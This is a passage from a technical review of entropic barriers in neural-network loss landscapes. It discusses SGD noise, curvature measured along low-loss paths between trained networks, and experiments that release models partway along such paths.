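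A similar formula gives the chance that a model released partway along the path reaches the far end before it returns to the near end. It is the integral of 1/W from the near end to the starting point, divided by the same integral over the whole path. The table gives the results of both formulas for a valley with a uniform neck in the middle tenth of its length. For the chance of crossing, the model starts 30 per cent of the way along.

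| Curvature in the neck | Relative density in the neck | Chance of reaching the far end first | Average crossing time, compared with no neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise | 1 | 30% | 1 |
| Doubled in 1 direction | 0.71 | 29% | 1.01 |
| 10% higher in 100 directions | 0.0085 | 2.4% | 11 |
| 10% higher in 1,000 directions | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |

Even a level valley with no narrow section takes time to cross, and most models released nearer to one end return to that end. Failure to cross is therefore evidence of an entropic barrier only if it happens more often than it would for models moving at random in such a valley.

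Escape times also vary widely around their average. Berglund explains escape from a minimum as a series of attempts, each with the same small chance of success. As the noise becomes weaker, the waiting times approach an exponential distribution, so the chance of escaping in the next stretch of time doesn't depend on how much time has already passed. The same reasoning applies to a narrow neck if the model moves around its own side many times before it gets through.

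A finite training run can make an improbable event look impossible. Suppose that a model would need one full training run, on average, to cross a level valley. With the neck of 100 directions, the average rises to about 11 runs, and a single run has a chance of roughly 8 per cent of crossing. Ten independent runs would include no crossings about 42 per cent of the time. With the neck of 1,000 directions, we would not see a crossing in any feasible number of runs. If we saw no crossings in ten runs, we could not tell which neck the model faced, although the first only slows it down and the second confines it for all practical purposes.

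### Entropy barriers in physics

The mathematics of necks is older than its use in deep learning. In *Diffusion past an entropy barrier* (1992), Robert Zwanzig studied diffusion in a tube of varying cross-section. Fick and Jacobs had already reduced this problem to one-dimensional motion past a barrier that comes only from the tube's varying width. Zwanzig rederived their equation, added corrections for the tube's curvature, and compared it with two cases that have exact solutions, finding it quite reliable as long as the curvature was not too great. Like the toy model of a valley, the reduction assumes that motion across the passage is much faster than motion along it. Burada and colleagues found that it fails under strong forces, which sweep particles along the middle of the channel before they can spread out.

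*Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* (Ritort, 1995) showed how slow a system with only entropic barriers can be. The model has N particles in N boxes, and each empty box lowers the energy, so the energy is lowest when all the particles are in one box. Particles move at random, one at a time, and at zero temperature the system rejects only moves that raise the energy. It can always move particles between occupied boxes without raising the energy, so it never gets trapped. But a box empties only when a run of chance moves takes out every particle in it, which becomes less likely as the particles collect in fewer boxes. In simulations with 5 to 20 particles, the typical time to reach the lowest energy grew as exp(0.67N), or about 23,000-fold over that range.

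The exponential growth with N resembles the factor r^(N/2) for a neck with N stiff directions. In both cases, many independent conditions must hold at once. The model's bottleneck lies on the way to a lower energy, whereas the two ends of a low-loss path between trained networks have about the same loss.

In *Glassy Mean-Field Dynamics of the Backgammon model* (the later name for Ritort's model of boxes), Franz and Ritort considered energetic and entropic barriers occurring together. They expect the waiting time to be the energetic factor exp(ΔE/T) multiplied by a ratio of volumes, the same two factors as in Kramers' law. According to the review *Glassy dynamics of kinetically constrained models*, systems dominated by energetic barriers stop completely at zero temperature after some brief initial motion, while those with entropic barriers continue to relax. This does not carry over to SGD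 on a level floor, because the same noise supplies both the temperature and the motion in training, whereas the random moves in Ritort's model continue at zero temperature.

Ritort's results also show how the temperature test can fail. Between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.1, his fitted formula gives a 35-fold increase in relaxation time, even though the model has no energetic barriers. As the model cools, fewer boxes are occupied and each holds more particles, so the bottleneck tightens. He concludes that the two kinds of barrier are hard to tell apart in experiments. Bagchi (2026), in *Entropic Necks, Dynamic Crossovers, and Fragility in Supercooled Liquids*, proposes that necks also narrow on cooling in liquids close to becoming glass, whose relaxation times can grow by 14 to 15 orders of magnitude over a modest range of temperatures. His theory doesn't derive the width of the necks from the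 forces between molecules. In a neural network, a clear contrast between the two barriers therefore depends on the walls being close to quadratic.

### When the noise hardly reaches the soft directions

The probabilities above assume equally strong noise in every direction, but the covariance of SGD noise is roughly proportional to the Hessian. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) derive this for the mean-square loss in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*. Near a minimum, their noise covariance is 2L/B times the Hessian, where L is the current loss and B is the batch size. They conclude that SGD is "frozen along the flat directions".

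A short calculation shows what this does to an entropic barrier. The effective potential is now η/(4B) times the trace of the Hessian. Let s be the small remaining variance of single-example gradients along the path, and suppose that it is constant. Random motion along the path then has an effective temperature of ηs/(2B), and the density ratio becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{neck})}{P(\text{minimum})}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\,\mathrm{tr}\,H}{2s}\right)$$

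The factor η/B cancels again, so scaling up the noise only makes the dynamics faster. Crossing gets harder, however, as the noise along the path weakens. If the trace rises by 10, the ratio is about 0.007 at s = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at s = 0.1. At s = 0 the model only drifts towards a lower trace, so crossing is forbidden. Trained networks should lie between this limit and the case of white noise, because their soft directions have small but nonzero curvatures.

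The factor L in the noise covariance adds another obstacle. As the training loss approaches zero, so does the noise, and the clock slows down for every kind of barrier. Mori and colleagues confirmed that the noise is roughly proportional to the loss late in training, using a fully connected network on images of clothing and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They also derived how long SGD takes to escape over an energetic barrier:

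$$\langle\tau\rangle\propto\left[\frac{L(\text{pass})}{L(\text{minimum})}\right]^{\frac{B}{\eta h}+1-\frac{n}{2}}$$

Here h is the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape, and n is the number of stiff directions. The escape time depends on the ratio of the two losses rather than their difference, because the noise grows as the loss rises.

To test the formula, Mori and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They measured how long SGD took to push the loss above various thresholds, averaged over 100 runs. The results followed the predicted power law with a measured curvature of 95.6 and n = 9. The team had estimated n at about ten, then chose 9 to fit the data. With these values, a batch size of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, the exponent is about 7, so doubling the loss at the pass makes the wait about 125 times longer. The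 experiment timed rises in loss as a stand-in for crossings and did not involve a second minimum.

The formula gives no crossing rate for an entropic barrier. On a level path the two losses are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the formula contains no barrier. Mori and colleagues also assume that the stiff directions stay the same throughout the region around a minimum and that SGD moves only within them. Crossing an entropic barrier requires moving along a soft direction while the curvature changes. Their work therefore supports the claim that SGD hardly diffuses along a level path, but it does not determine how long SGD takes to cross a neck.

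Other features of SGD noise could make crossing easier. Huang and Deng review evidence that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large kicks are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. A model could then leave a region in a few long jumps, and the time needed would depend mainly on the region's width and hardly on its depth. Such a jump need not pass through a neck. But the evidence is disputed, and the large gradients in language models may reflect word frequencies in the training text. Huang and Deng also describe proposals that SGD's steady circulation through the landscape helps it explore wide valleys. The equilibrium formula r^(−N/2) includes neither effect.

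### The meaning of "effectively forbidden"

Di Carlo and colleagues state that nothing in the dynamics forbids a model from crossing an entropic barrier. They call a crossing "statistically extremely unlikely" and therefore describe the model as "effectively forbidden" from making one. The average wait for a crossing would be much longer than any training run. "Effectively forbidden" is thus relative to the length of training, and can describe anything from a barrier that one run in a hundred crosses to one that no run ever will.

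They report no crossing rate that would place their barriers on this scale. In their experiments, models drift back towards an end of the path, which establishes the direction of the push. The rate also depends on the full height of the barrier. Under white noise, calculating that height requires the curvature in every stiff direction, so their two main measures of curvature, the largest eigenvalue and the trace, are not enough.

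For example, if there are 1,000 stiff directions, each with a curvature of 1, the trace is 1,000. If the trace doubles because every curvature doubles, the density in the neck falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ of its value at the minimum. If it doubles because a single curvature rises from 1 to 1,001, the density falls only to about 0.03 of that value. Di Carlo and colleagues find that the part of the spectrum they estimated shifts upwards as a whole, which suggests the stronger barrier. However, they estimated this spectrum from 1,024 training images and did not calculate a probability from it.

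The calculation also covers only one neck. If several separate necks connect the same two regions, their crossing rates add up, and the widest neck contributes most. If each neck had a density ratio of 2 × 10⁻²¹, it would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ of them to bring the combined ratio up to one in a thousand. Having many equally narrow necks is therefore unlikely to make crossing much more probable, but one much wider neck would be enough. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that many low-loss paths connect a pair of minima and that their search methods favour some of them. A low probability of crossing along one path therefore doesn't limit how often a model might cross by another.

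## Measurement: curvature along low-loss paths

An entropic barrier requires the loss to rise more steeply to either side of a path near its middle than near its ends. To test for this, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNet-16-4 networks, a 16-layer convolutional design with layers four times the standard width, on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They used momentum, a weight decay of 0.0005 and randomly flipped and cropped images. They then joined pairs of trained networks by low-loss paths and estimated the curvature at points along each path.

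### How AutoNEB finds a path

The paths come from AutoNEB (Automated Nudged Elastic Band), a method from molecular physics that Draxler and colleagues had applied to neural networks. It searches for the minimum energy path, the path whose highest loss is as low as possible.

The search starts with a few networks, called pivots, spaced evenly along the straight line between two trained networks. The two ends stay fixed. In the mechanical picture behind the method, springs of stiffness k join neighbouring pivots p, and gradient descent lowers the combined energy

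$$E=\sum_i L(p_i)+\frac{k}{2}\sum_i\lVert p_{i+1}-p_i\rVert^2$$

If the springs are too weak, the pivots slide away from high-loss regions, leaving the fewest pivots where the loss is highest. Springs that are too stiff pull the chain straight, so it cuts through high-loss regions. "Nudging" avoids both problems by letting the loss move each pivot only at right angles to the path and the springs move it only along the path. Draxler and colleagues found no stiffness that worked for all their networks, so they dropped the springs and respaced the pivots at every step.

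The loss can still be high between two pivots, so after each round the algorithm checks nine points on every segment. It adds a pivot where the loss exceeds the value interpolated from the two neighbouring pivots by at least 20 per cent of the range of losses along the path. Draxler and colleagues ran 14 rounds, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001. In a typical ResNet-20 search, the first four rounds cut the highest loss by a factor of five, and the first round at a learning rate of 0.01 then halved it.

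AutoNEB can converge to a path that is only locally optimal. In that case, Draxler and colleagues look for a detour through a third minimum. Joining a path from A to B with one from B to C gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is no higher than the highest loss on either of the two paths.

Di Carlo and colleagues use a shorter schedule, with learning rates of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. They keep the length of each segment fixed while the pivots move, and new pivots split existing segments, so the pivots end up closer together near the middle of the path. They plot curvature against a pivot's position in the chain rather than its distance along the path, which stretches the middle of the path and compresses the ends. This does not change the height of a bump in curvature, but it does change the slope. The entropic force depends on how fast curvature changes with distance, so it cannot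 be read from the slope of the plot.

### Three estimates of curvature

Power iteration estimates the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to unit length and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the stiffest component the most. If two directions have curvatures of 100 and 0.01, one multiplication increases the stiffer component relative to the other by a factor of 10,000, but if the curvatures are 100 and 90, 20 multiplications increase it by a factor of only 8. Software can compute the product of the Hessian and a vector without writing out the matrix, in time proportional to the number of parameters.

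For the trace, Di Carlo and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix, which requires only first derivatives. Let p be the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, and let the score s be the gradient of ln p with respect to the parameters. The Hessian of the loss on this one example is

$$-\nabla^2\ln p(y\,|\,x)=s\,s^{\top}-\frac{\nabla^2 p(y\,|\,x)}{p(y\,|\,x)}$$

If the labels followed the network's own probabilities, the last term would average to the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. Only the average of ss^⊤, which is the Fisher matrix, would remain. Real labels come from the data, so the two matrices agree only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often each label occurs. Di Carlo and colleagues therefore rely on the approximation near a minimum of a calibrated network.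 The trace of the Fisher matrix is the average squared length of s.

The third estimate covers part of the spectrum. Di Carlo and colleagues collect the scores for 1,024 training images in a matrix with one column for each class of each image, or 10,240 columns in total. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives at most 10,240 leading curvatures, and all other directions count as perfectly flat.

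### Results inside the paths

Di Carlo and colleagues find no loss barrier on their paths, and the loss is often lower along a path than at its ends. They suggest that the coupling between neighbouring pivots reduces the noise on each pivot, which lets it settle at a lower loss. The highest point on the ResNet-20 paths of Draxler and colleagues, by contrast, had twice the loss of the minima.

Curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, rises inside the paths and falls only near the ends. The pattern holds for several pairs of networks and for repeated searches with different random seeds. Di Carlo and colleagues call the rise "sharp" and plot it, but they do not give the factor by which curvature increases in their text.

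Lower loss would normally go with lower curvature in networks that fit their training data this well. For a two-class example where the network assigns probability δ to the wrong class, the curvature is δ(1 − δ) times the squared sensitivity of the output score to the parameters. If the loss drops from 0.02 to 0.01, δ(1 − δ) roughly halves, so the squared sensitivity has to double just to keep the curvature constant. The outputs must therefore be more sensitive to small parameter changes inside the path than at its ends.

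Di Carlo and colleagues estimated part of the spectrum for one pair of networks and concluded from its upward shift that curvature increases in all directions. Their estimate supports only the narrower claim that the measured curvatures, compared rank by rank, are higher inside the path than at its ends. The corresponding directions may change along the path, and the estimate, based on 1,024 images, doesn't cover directions outside the measured part of the spectrum. This is still the most informative of the three results, because a rise in every measured curvature implies a push towards the ends under both white noise and noise that follows the Hessian.

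The largest eigenvalue dips slightly near the ends of the path before it rises. Di Carlo and colleagues regard the dip as an artefact of measuring the Hessian where the gradient is not quite zero, and point out that it is absent from the Fisher estimates. But power iteration uses the Hessian itself, which exists at every point, whereas the Fisher matrix is an approximation that depends on being near a minimum. The dip may therefore be real, in which case the flattest point by this measure lies just inside the path rather than at an end.

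The Fisher approximation is less of a problem for the main result, partly because the largest eigenvalue, which doesn't rely on it, also rises. The approximation also probably understates the bump in the trace. Di Carlo and colleagues define the Fisher matrix as an average over the labels in the training data rather than labels drawn from the network's probabilities. In the two-class example, this replaces δ(1 − δ) with δ², which understates the curvature about 50-fold at a loss of 0.02 and about 100-fold at 0.01. If the loss fell from 0.02 to 0.01 on entering the path, a measured doubling of the trace would correspond to a fourfold rise in curvature.

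### Different training at the ends and inside

The pivots inside a path are trained differently from the networks at its ends. Gradient descent tends to sharpen a network until its sharpness reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a lower learning rate could produce sharper pivots. The pivots may be sharper only because of how AutoNEB trained them.

Di Carlo and colleagues reply that the loss drops between the first and second pivots and then stays roughly constant, while the largest eigenvalue and the trace continue to rise. If sharpness were only a by-product of reaching a lower loss, it should level off with the loss. The final learning rates are also evidence against the objection. The end networks finish at a learning rate η of 0.00016 and the pivots at 0.001, so the limit of 2/η is about 12,500 at the ends and 2,000 at the pivots. This limit alone would allow the ends to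 be sharper than the middle.

This reply is incomplete because the pivots also differed in their training. AutoNEB adds pivots between rounds, and a pivot added after the rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 never trains at that rate. New pivots accumulate near the middle of the path, so pivots there have on average trained for less time at high learning rates, where noise pushes networks most strongly towards flat regions. The end networks trained for 60 epochs at 0.1, longer than any pivot. Part of the steady rise in curvature towards the middle could therefore come from the pivots' shorter training.

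A simple control would be to run a copy of an end network through the pivots' schedule without moving it along a path, then measure its curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues do not report this control, but they do find a similar bump on straight paths between networks that shared their early training. The interior points of those paths are not optimised, so the AutoNEB schedule cannot be the only cause of such bumps.

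### Rescaling the weights

Curvature also depends on how a network's parameters represent its function. Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by it leaves the output unchanged. The toy network with the loss ½(ab − 1)², for example, computes the same function at (1, 1) and at the sharper point (4, ¼). Curvature is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a network handles new data.

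Di Carlo and colleagues answer that they use curvature to explain how SGD moves, and SGD updates the raw parameters. The loss rises more steeply around a network at (4, ¼) than around one at (1, 1), and this changes how noise affects the network. They add that the loss has no gradient along directions in which rescaling leaves the function unchanged.

The first point is right about the force. The second needs a qualification, because noise can push the network even where the loss has no slope. Label noise moves the toy network along its curve of solutions from (4, ¼) to (1, 1) without changing its function. Noise might likewise move a model from a sharp point inside a path to flatter parameters that compute the same function, without returning it to either end. The curvature that AutoNEB finds at a pivot may therefore be higher than necessary for the function the pivot computes.

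In networks with normalisation layers, such as Wide ResNets, the weights in front of such a layer can also grow or shrink without affecting the output. For these weights, with c any positive number,

$$L(c\,\theta)=L(\theta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad H(c\,\theta)=\frac{1}{c^{2}}\,H(\theta)$$

Shrinking the weights thus raises every curvature. AutoNEB starts from a straight line between two networks, and the weights are usually smaller in the middle of such a line than at its ends. For example, if the two networks' weight vectors are equally long and at right angles, the vector halfway between them is 0.71 times as long, which alone would double all the curvatures. The pivots can grow or shrink again as AutoNEB moves them, so the effect on the finished path could be large or small. A plot of weight size along the path would help show which, but Di Carlo and colleagues do not include one.

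If smaller weights cause much of the bump, the force they produce is still real. But the barrier would then be easy to avoid, because a model could cross along a path on which the weights keep their size. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) studies paths of this general kind. It removes the network's symmetries and then follows geodesics, the shortest remaining paths, instead of straight lines. It also matches up the hidden units of the two networks, since their order is arbitrary, and this eliminates the barriers that can remain on paths with one optimised bend. The paper measures classification error, so it doesn't show whether a curvature bump would remain on these paths.

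### Flatter routes

Di Carlo and colleagues answer the objection that AutoNEB and straight lines may each be biased towards certain low-loss paths by replying that the curvature has a similar profile on both. This agreement is less informative than it seems, because AutoNEB joins networks from separate runs, while the straight lines join networks that shared the early part of their training. Neither method uses the curvature across the path, so neither selects for flat paths over sharp ones at the same loss.

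Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, give some idea of how much flatter a path can be. They joined two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a smooth curve that has two adjustable control points, and fitted the curve in two ways. The ordinary method lowers the average loss on the curve. Their own method finds the worst loss within 0.05 of each point on the curve and lowers the average of those losses, which penalises steep walls. They measured sharpness as the rise in loss when the parameters move 0.05 in the worst direction.

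| Curve between two ResNet-18 networks | Average sharpness | Sharpness at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted for low loss | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Fitted for low loss nearby | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Sharpness peaks at the midpoint of both curves. Fitting for flatness cuts the peak by 48 per cent, so flatter routes exist between these two networks, but a peak remains. This result is the closest independent counterpart to the profiles of Di Carlo and colleagues. A still flatter route may exist, because two control points allow only simple curves and the method optimises average sharpness along the curve rather than its peak.

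The comparison with a Hessian profile is loose. In the direction of steepest ascent, which Calatrava and colleagues use to approximate the worst direction, a step of length ρ raises the loss by about

$$\rho\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert+\tfrac12\,\rho^{2}h$$

where h is the curvature in that direction. At ρ = 0.05, a rise of 0.69 could come from a curvature of about 550 with no slope, or from a slope of about 14 with no curvature. The ordinary curve isn't level, since its test loss peaks at 0.29 at the midpoint, so slope could contribute to the result. Calatrava and colleagues also trained the end networks for only 30 epochs, fitted the curve with weaker weight decay than the ends, and tested one pair of networks for each design.

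Other recent work on connecting paths measures different things. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, build a path from a straight line and ten sine waves, with a penalty on long detours. They compare paths by their highest loss and find that, in small networks, mostly classifiers of handwritten digits, solutions from SGD have lower loss barriers between them than solutions from a method that uses curvature to choose its steps. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives low-loss curves from the symmetries of the parameters, but it calculates how much the path itself bends, not how steeply the loss rises around it.

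*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) trains two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate of 0.1 without weight decay, which produces sharper minima than usual, and still finds a low-loss path between them. It measures sharpness at the minima but not along the path. Measuring it along the path would be a good test of the theory. If the path were flatter than its ends, the theory would predict a push into the path, the reverse of what Di Carlo and colleagues infer for ordinary networks.

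No one appears to have published a replication of the curvature profiles of Di Carlo and colleagues. The evidence for a Hessian bump on paths between independently trained networks therefore comes from one design, one data set and one method of finding paths.

### The path of lowest free energy

Even a perfect search for the path of lowest loss could miss the route that noisy training is most likely to take. Under white noise, the easiest route is the one with the lowest peak in free energy rather than in loss, so it may cross a small rise in loss if it is wide enough.

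Suppose two routes join the same pair of minima. The first has constant loss but passes through a neck where 1,000 curvatures are 10 per cent higher than at the ends. The second keeps its width throughout, but its loss rises by 0.016, about the average barrier height that Draxler and colleagues found for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the density of models at the neck of the first route and at the highest point of the second, relative to the density at the minima.

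| Temperature T | Level route with a neck | Wide route with a rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.0003 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

AutoNEB would choose the level route at every temperature because it compares only the loss. Above a temperature of about 0.00034, however, a crossing is more likely on the wide route. The best route can therefore change as the learning rate falls during a run, and the height of the bump on a minimum energy path doesn't measure how well the two networks are separated early in training, when the noise is strongest.

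A better search would move each pivot down the slope of the free energy instead of the loss. This takes a lot of computation because the slope of the entropic term depends on how the curvatures change from point to point, which involves third derivatives of the loss. The method of Calatrava and colleagues is a substitute that needs less computation, but it penalises the worst direction at each point, whereas the free energy includes contributions from all the stiff directions. Local entropy, which Huang and Deng describe in their review, is closer to the free energy. It favours points with an exponentially large number of low-loss solutions nearby, even if their own loss is not the lowest.

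The appropriate free energy also depends on the SGD noise. In the exactly solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), as in the linear networks of Ziyin and colleagues, SGD selects the solutions with the smallest gradient fluctuations, which can be arbitrarily sharp. In such cases, a rise in the Hessian along a path would not imply that SGD is pushed back toward the ends of the path, and it would be more relevant to measure how the gradient fluctuations vary along it.

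Di Carlo and colleagues measured the trace of the Fisher matrix along the paths. With labels from the training data, this trace is the average squared gradient of a single example. Where the average gradient is close to zero, multiplying the trace by η/(4B) gives the penalty that Ziyin and colleagues derived for SGD with batch size B. The trace is therefore a good measure of the quantity that SGD reduces in their theory, although it is a poor measure of the Hessian for a confident network. Its rise inside the paths would imply a push towards the ends even if noise and curvature were not closely aligned.

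## Intervention: releasing models partway along a path

Higher curvature in the middle of a path implies a push towards the ends only if real training noise acts roughly as the theory assumes. Di Carlo and colleagues therefore tested for the push directly. They set a network's parameters to a chosen point on one of their AutoNEB paths, trained it further with SGD, and recorded where along the path it went.

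### Projected SGD

Under ordinary SGD, a network released on the path soon leaves it. To keep the network on the path, Di Carlo and colleagues use a variant they call k-step projected SGD. After every k ordinary steps, the algorithm replaces the network's parameters with the nearest point on the path, which is a chain of straight segments. They use k = 15. They record the network's position as its distance along the path divided by the path's total length, so the two ends are at 0 and 1.

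Projecting after every step would keep the network closer to the path, but it would also remove the entropic effect. In the toy valley with loss ½g(y)x², the push along the valley is −½g′(y)x², which is zero on the floor, where x = 0. The first step after a projection therefore adds only zero-mean noise. This noise moves the network off the floor, so the push acts from the second step onwards. Projecting after every step would return x to zero before the push could act, leaving only a random walk.

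The toy valley also gives the share of the push that survives. Let a = 1 − ηg, where η is the learning rate and g the curvature. After n steps from the floor, the variance of x has reached a share 1 − a²ⁿ of its final value. Averaged over the k steps between projections, the push is the following share of its full strength:

$$1-\frac{1-a^{2k}}{k\,(1-a^{2})}$$

| Curvature of the direction | Share of the push that survives (η = 0.02, k = 15) |
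|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 93% |

The procedure keeps most of the push from the stiffest directions but little of the push from softer ones, so it should understate the push on an unprojected network at the same point. A larger k would keep more of the push but let the network stray further before each projection.

### Drift towards the ends

The main runs use plain SGD, without momentum, at a learning rate of 0.02 and a batch size of 16. Networks released at several points along the path all move back to the nearer end, which is also flatter. Those released deeper inside the path take longer to get there.

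Di Carlo and colleagues then varied the noise for networks released between the second and third pivots. Smaller batches and larger learning rates each bring the network back faster. They measure time as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, to account for the longer steps taken at larger learning rates.

The loss falls between the first and second pivots, so as a network returns to the end of the path, its loss has to rise over the last stretch. The network returns anyway, which is consistent with descending the free energy but not with descending the loss alone.

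A return to the nearer end is weak evidence of a push on its own. On a level path with no push, a network released a tenth of the way along would reach the nearer end first 90 per cent of the time, and ten such runs would all do so about 35 per cent of the time. A random walk would also speed up with smaller batches and larger learning rates, but it would have no preferred direction and would not keep the network at the end once it arrived. Di Carlo and colleagues describe a persistent drift towards the end in repeated runs with different noise, which is better evidence for a push than the destination or the speed.

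Some of that push might occur without batch noise. The stability limit on curvature, 2/η, is 100 in the test but was 2,000 when the pivots finished training, so parts of the path could be too sharp for training to be stable in the test. At a curvature of 110, for example, each step multiplies the size of a sideways displacement by 1.2, which makes it 15 times as large after 15 steps. This growth would push the network towards flatter parts of the path even with full-batch gradients. Below the limit, the effect becomes part of the ordinary entropic push by increasing the variance across the valley. In the formula Wei and Schwab derive, this variance is proportional to 1/(2 − ηλ), where λ is the curvature. At η = 0.02, it is twice its value near zero curvature when λ is 50, and ten times that value when λ is 90.

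In this simple picture, the stability limit does not depend on the batch size, so it cannot easily explain why smaller batches speed up the return. It could explain part of the effect of the learning rate, since a higher rate lowers the limit. But the projections also distort the comparison of learning rates, because with k fixed at 15, a higher rate lets the network travel further between projections. In a direction of curvature 1, raising the rate from 0.02 to 0.1 increases the surviving share of the push from 23 to 66 per cent, and the drift becomes about 15 times as fast per unit of effective time instead of five times. The comparison of batch sizes is therefore cleaner. A full-batch run from the same starting points would show how much drift remains without batch noise, but Di Carlo and colleagues do not describe one.

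### Adam and Nesterov momentum

Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the test with two other optimizers, Nesterov momentum and Adam. Nesterov momentum evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current parameters. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also uses momentum and divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. The network returns faster with either optimizer than with plain SGD, whether time is measured in updates or in updates multiplied by the learning rate. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that both optimizers respond more strongly than SGD to changes in curvature, and that entropic forces may matter more in training that uses them.

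This conclusion depends on the learning rates used for the two optimizers, which they do not state in their text. Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, proved that at small learning rates SGD with learning rate γ and momentum β behaves like plain SGD with learning rate γ/(1 − β), including while it drifts along a valley of minima. At the common value β = 0.9, this is ten times the nominal rate. With the rates matched in this way, a single momentum step in their example has only a nineteenth of the variance of a plain SGD step. But successive steps share the same gradient noise, so the variance of the position eventually grows just as fast as under plain SGD.

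If the Nesterov run used a nominal rate of 0.02, it should therefore be compared with plain SGD at 0.2. *Flatter, faster* (Cowsik, Can and Glorioso, 2022) quantifies the speed-up for standard momentum and label noise. The number of steps needed to drift a fixed distance along a zero-loss valley is proportional to (1 − β)²/η², so raising β from 0 to 0.9 at the same nominal rate cuts it by a factor of about 100. Multiplying the number of updates by the nominal rate does not remove this factor. Projections every 15 steps would reduce the speed-up, since momentum of 0.9 takes about ten steps to build up. The theory predicts a faster return under Nesterov momentum based on the higher effective learning rate alone.

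Adam is harder to compare because it rescales the gradient, which changes what its nominal learning rate means. Small gradients do not necessarily produce small steps, so Adam can keep the network moving on a path with very low loss, where SGD's noisy steps shrink. The two optimisers also reduce different measures of sharpness. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) proved in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that, with label noise, Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas SGD reduces the sum of the entries themselves.

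The two measures can rank the same points differently. Suppose that the diagonal entries are 36 and 1 at one point of a valley, and 16 and 16 at another. The sums are 37 and 32, so SGD drifts to the second point. The sums of square roots are 7 and 8, so Adam drifts to the first. Adam's return to the end of the path suggests that its measure also rises towards the middle. It does not establish that the force on Adam is a stronger version of the force on SGD.

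### Relaxation time and batch size

In the simple theory, the entropic push is proportional to η/B, so the time needed to drift a given distance along a level floor should be proportional to the batch size B.

Di Carlo and colleagues measured the relaxation time, which they define as the time for the distance from the end to fall by a factor of e (about 2.7). They released networks at the second pivot with different batch sizes and a learning rate of 0.02. The relaxation time grows with batch size, and they find that an exponential describes the growth well. They do not comment on the difference from the linear prediction.

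An opposing slope in the loss is one possible explanation. Between the second pivot and the end, the entropic push has to overcome just such a slope. Let the push be c/B and the slope s, and treat both as constant over the stretch. The relaxation time is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{c/B-s}=\frac{B}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1-B/B^{*}},\qquad B^{*}=\frac{c}{s}$$

For small batches, the time grows almost linearly with batch size. As the batch size approaches B*, the push barely exceeds the slope and the time grows without limit. Using B* = 256 as an example, the table compares this result with a level floor and with an exponential that matches the result at the smallest and largest batches. Times are relative to the time at a batch size of 16.

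| Batch size | Level floor | Opposing slope, B* = 256 | Exponential with the same ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 4 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 128 | 8 | 15 | 15 |

With a handful of batch sizes and some scatter between runs, the last two columns could be hard to tell apart. Training with batches larger than B* would be one test, because networks would move inwards if there were an opposing slope, whereas the exponential predicts a return at every batch size. Releasing networks deeper inside the path, where the loss is roughly constant, would be another, because growth should be closer to linear there. Di Carlo and colleagues report neither test, so the opposing slope is a conjecture about their result.

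Kramers' law could also explain the exponential dependence on batch size. The wait to cross an energetic barrier grows as exp(ΔL/T), and since T is proportional to 1/B, the wait grows exponentially with batch size. If the loss rose too steeply near the end of the path for the average force to overcome, networks might cross only through unusually large random fluctuations. Runs would then pause for very different lengths of time before moving, instead of drifting steadily, and the exponential would reflect this energetic barrier rather than the strength of the entropic force.

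The rule that noise is proportional to η/B may fail here. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies the noise near minima and explains why the rule breaks down at large learning rates and small batches. A batch size of 16 could be small enough for this to happen.

Normalisation layers typically use the mean and variance of the current batch, so changing the batch size changes the average gradient as well as the noise around it. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) avoided this in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* by computing these statistics over groups of 128 images whatever the batch size. Di Carlo and colleagues mention no such precaution, so the loss landscape may change slightly when a network trained with batches of 256 is released with batches of 16.

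### How the noise compares with ordinary training

The test used a different batch size, learning rate and momentum from the training that produced the end networks. Smith and colleagues give a common scale for the noise. For a fixed training set, it is proportional to

$$\frac{\eta}{B\,(1-\beta)}$$

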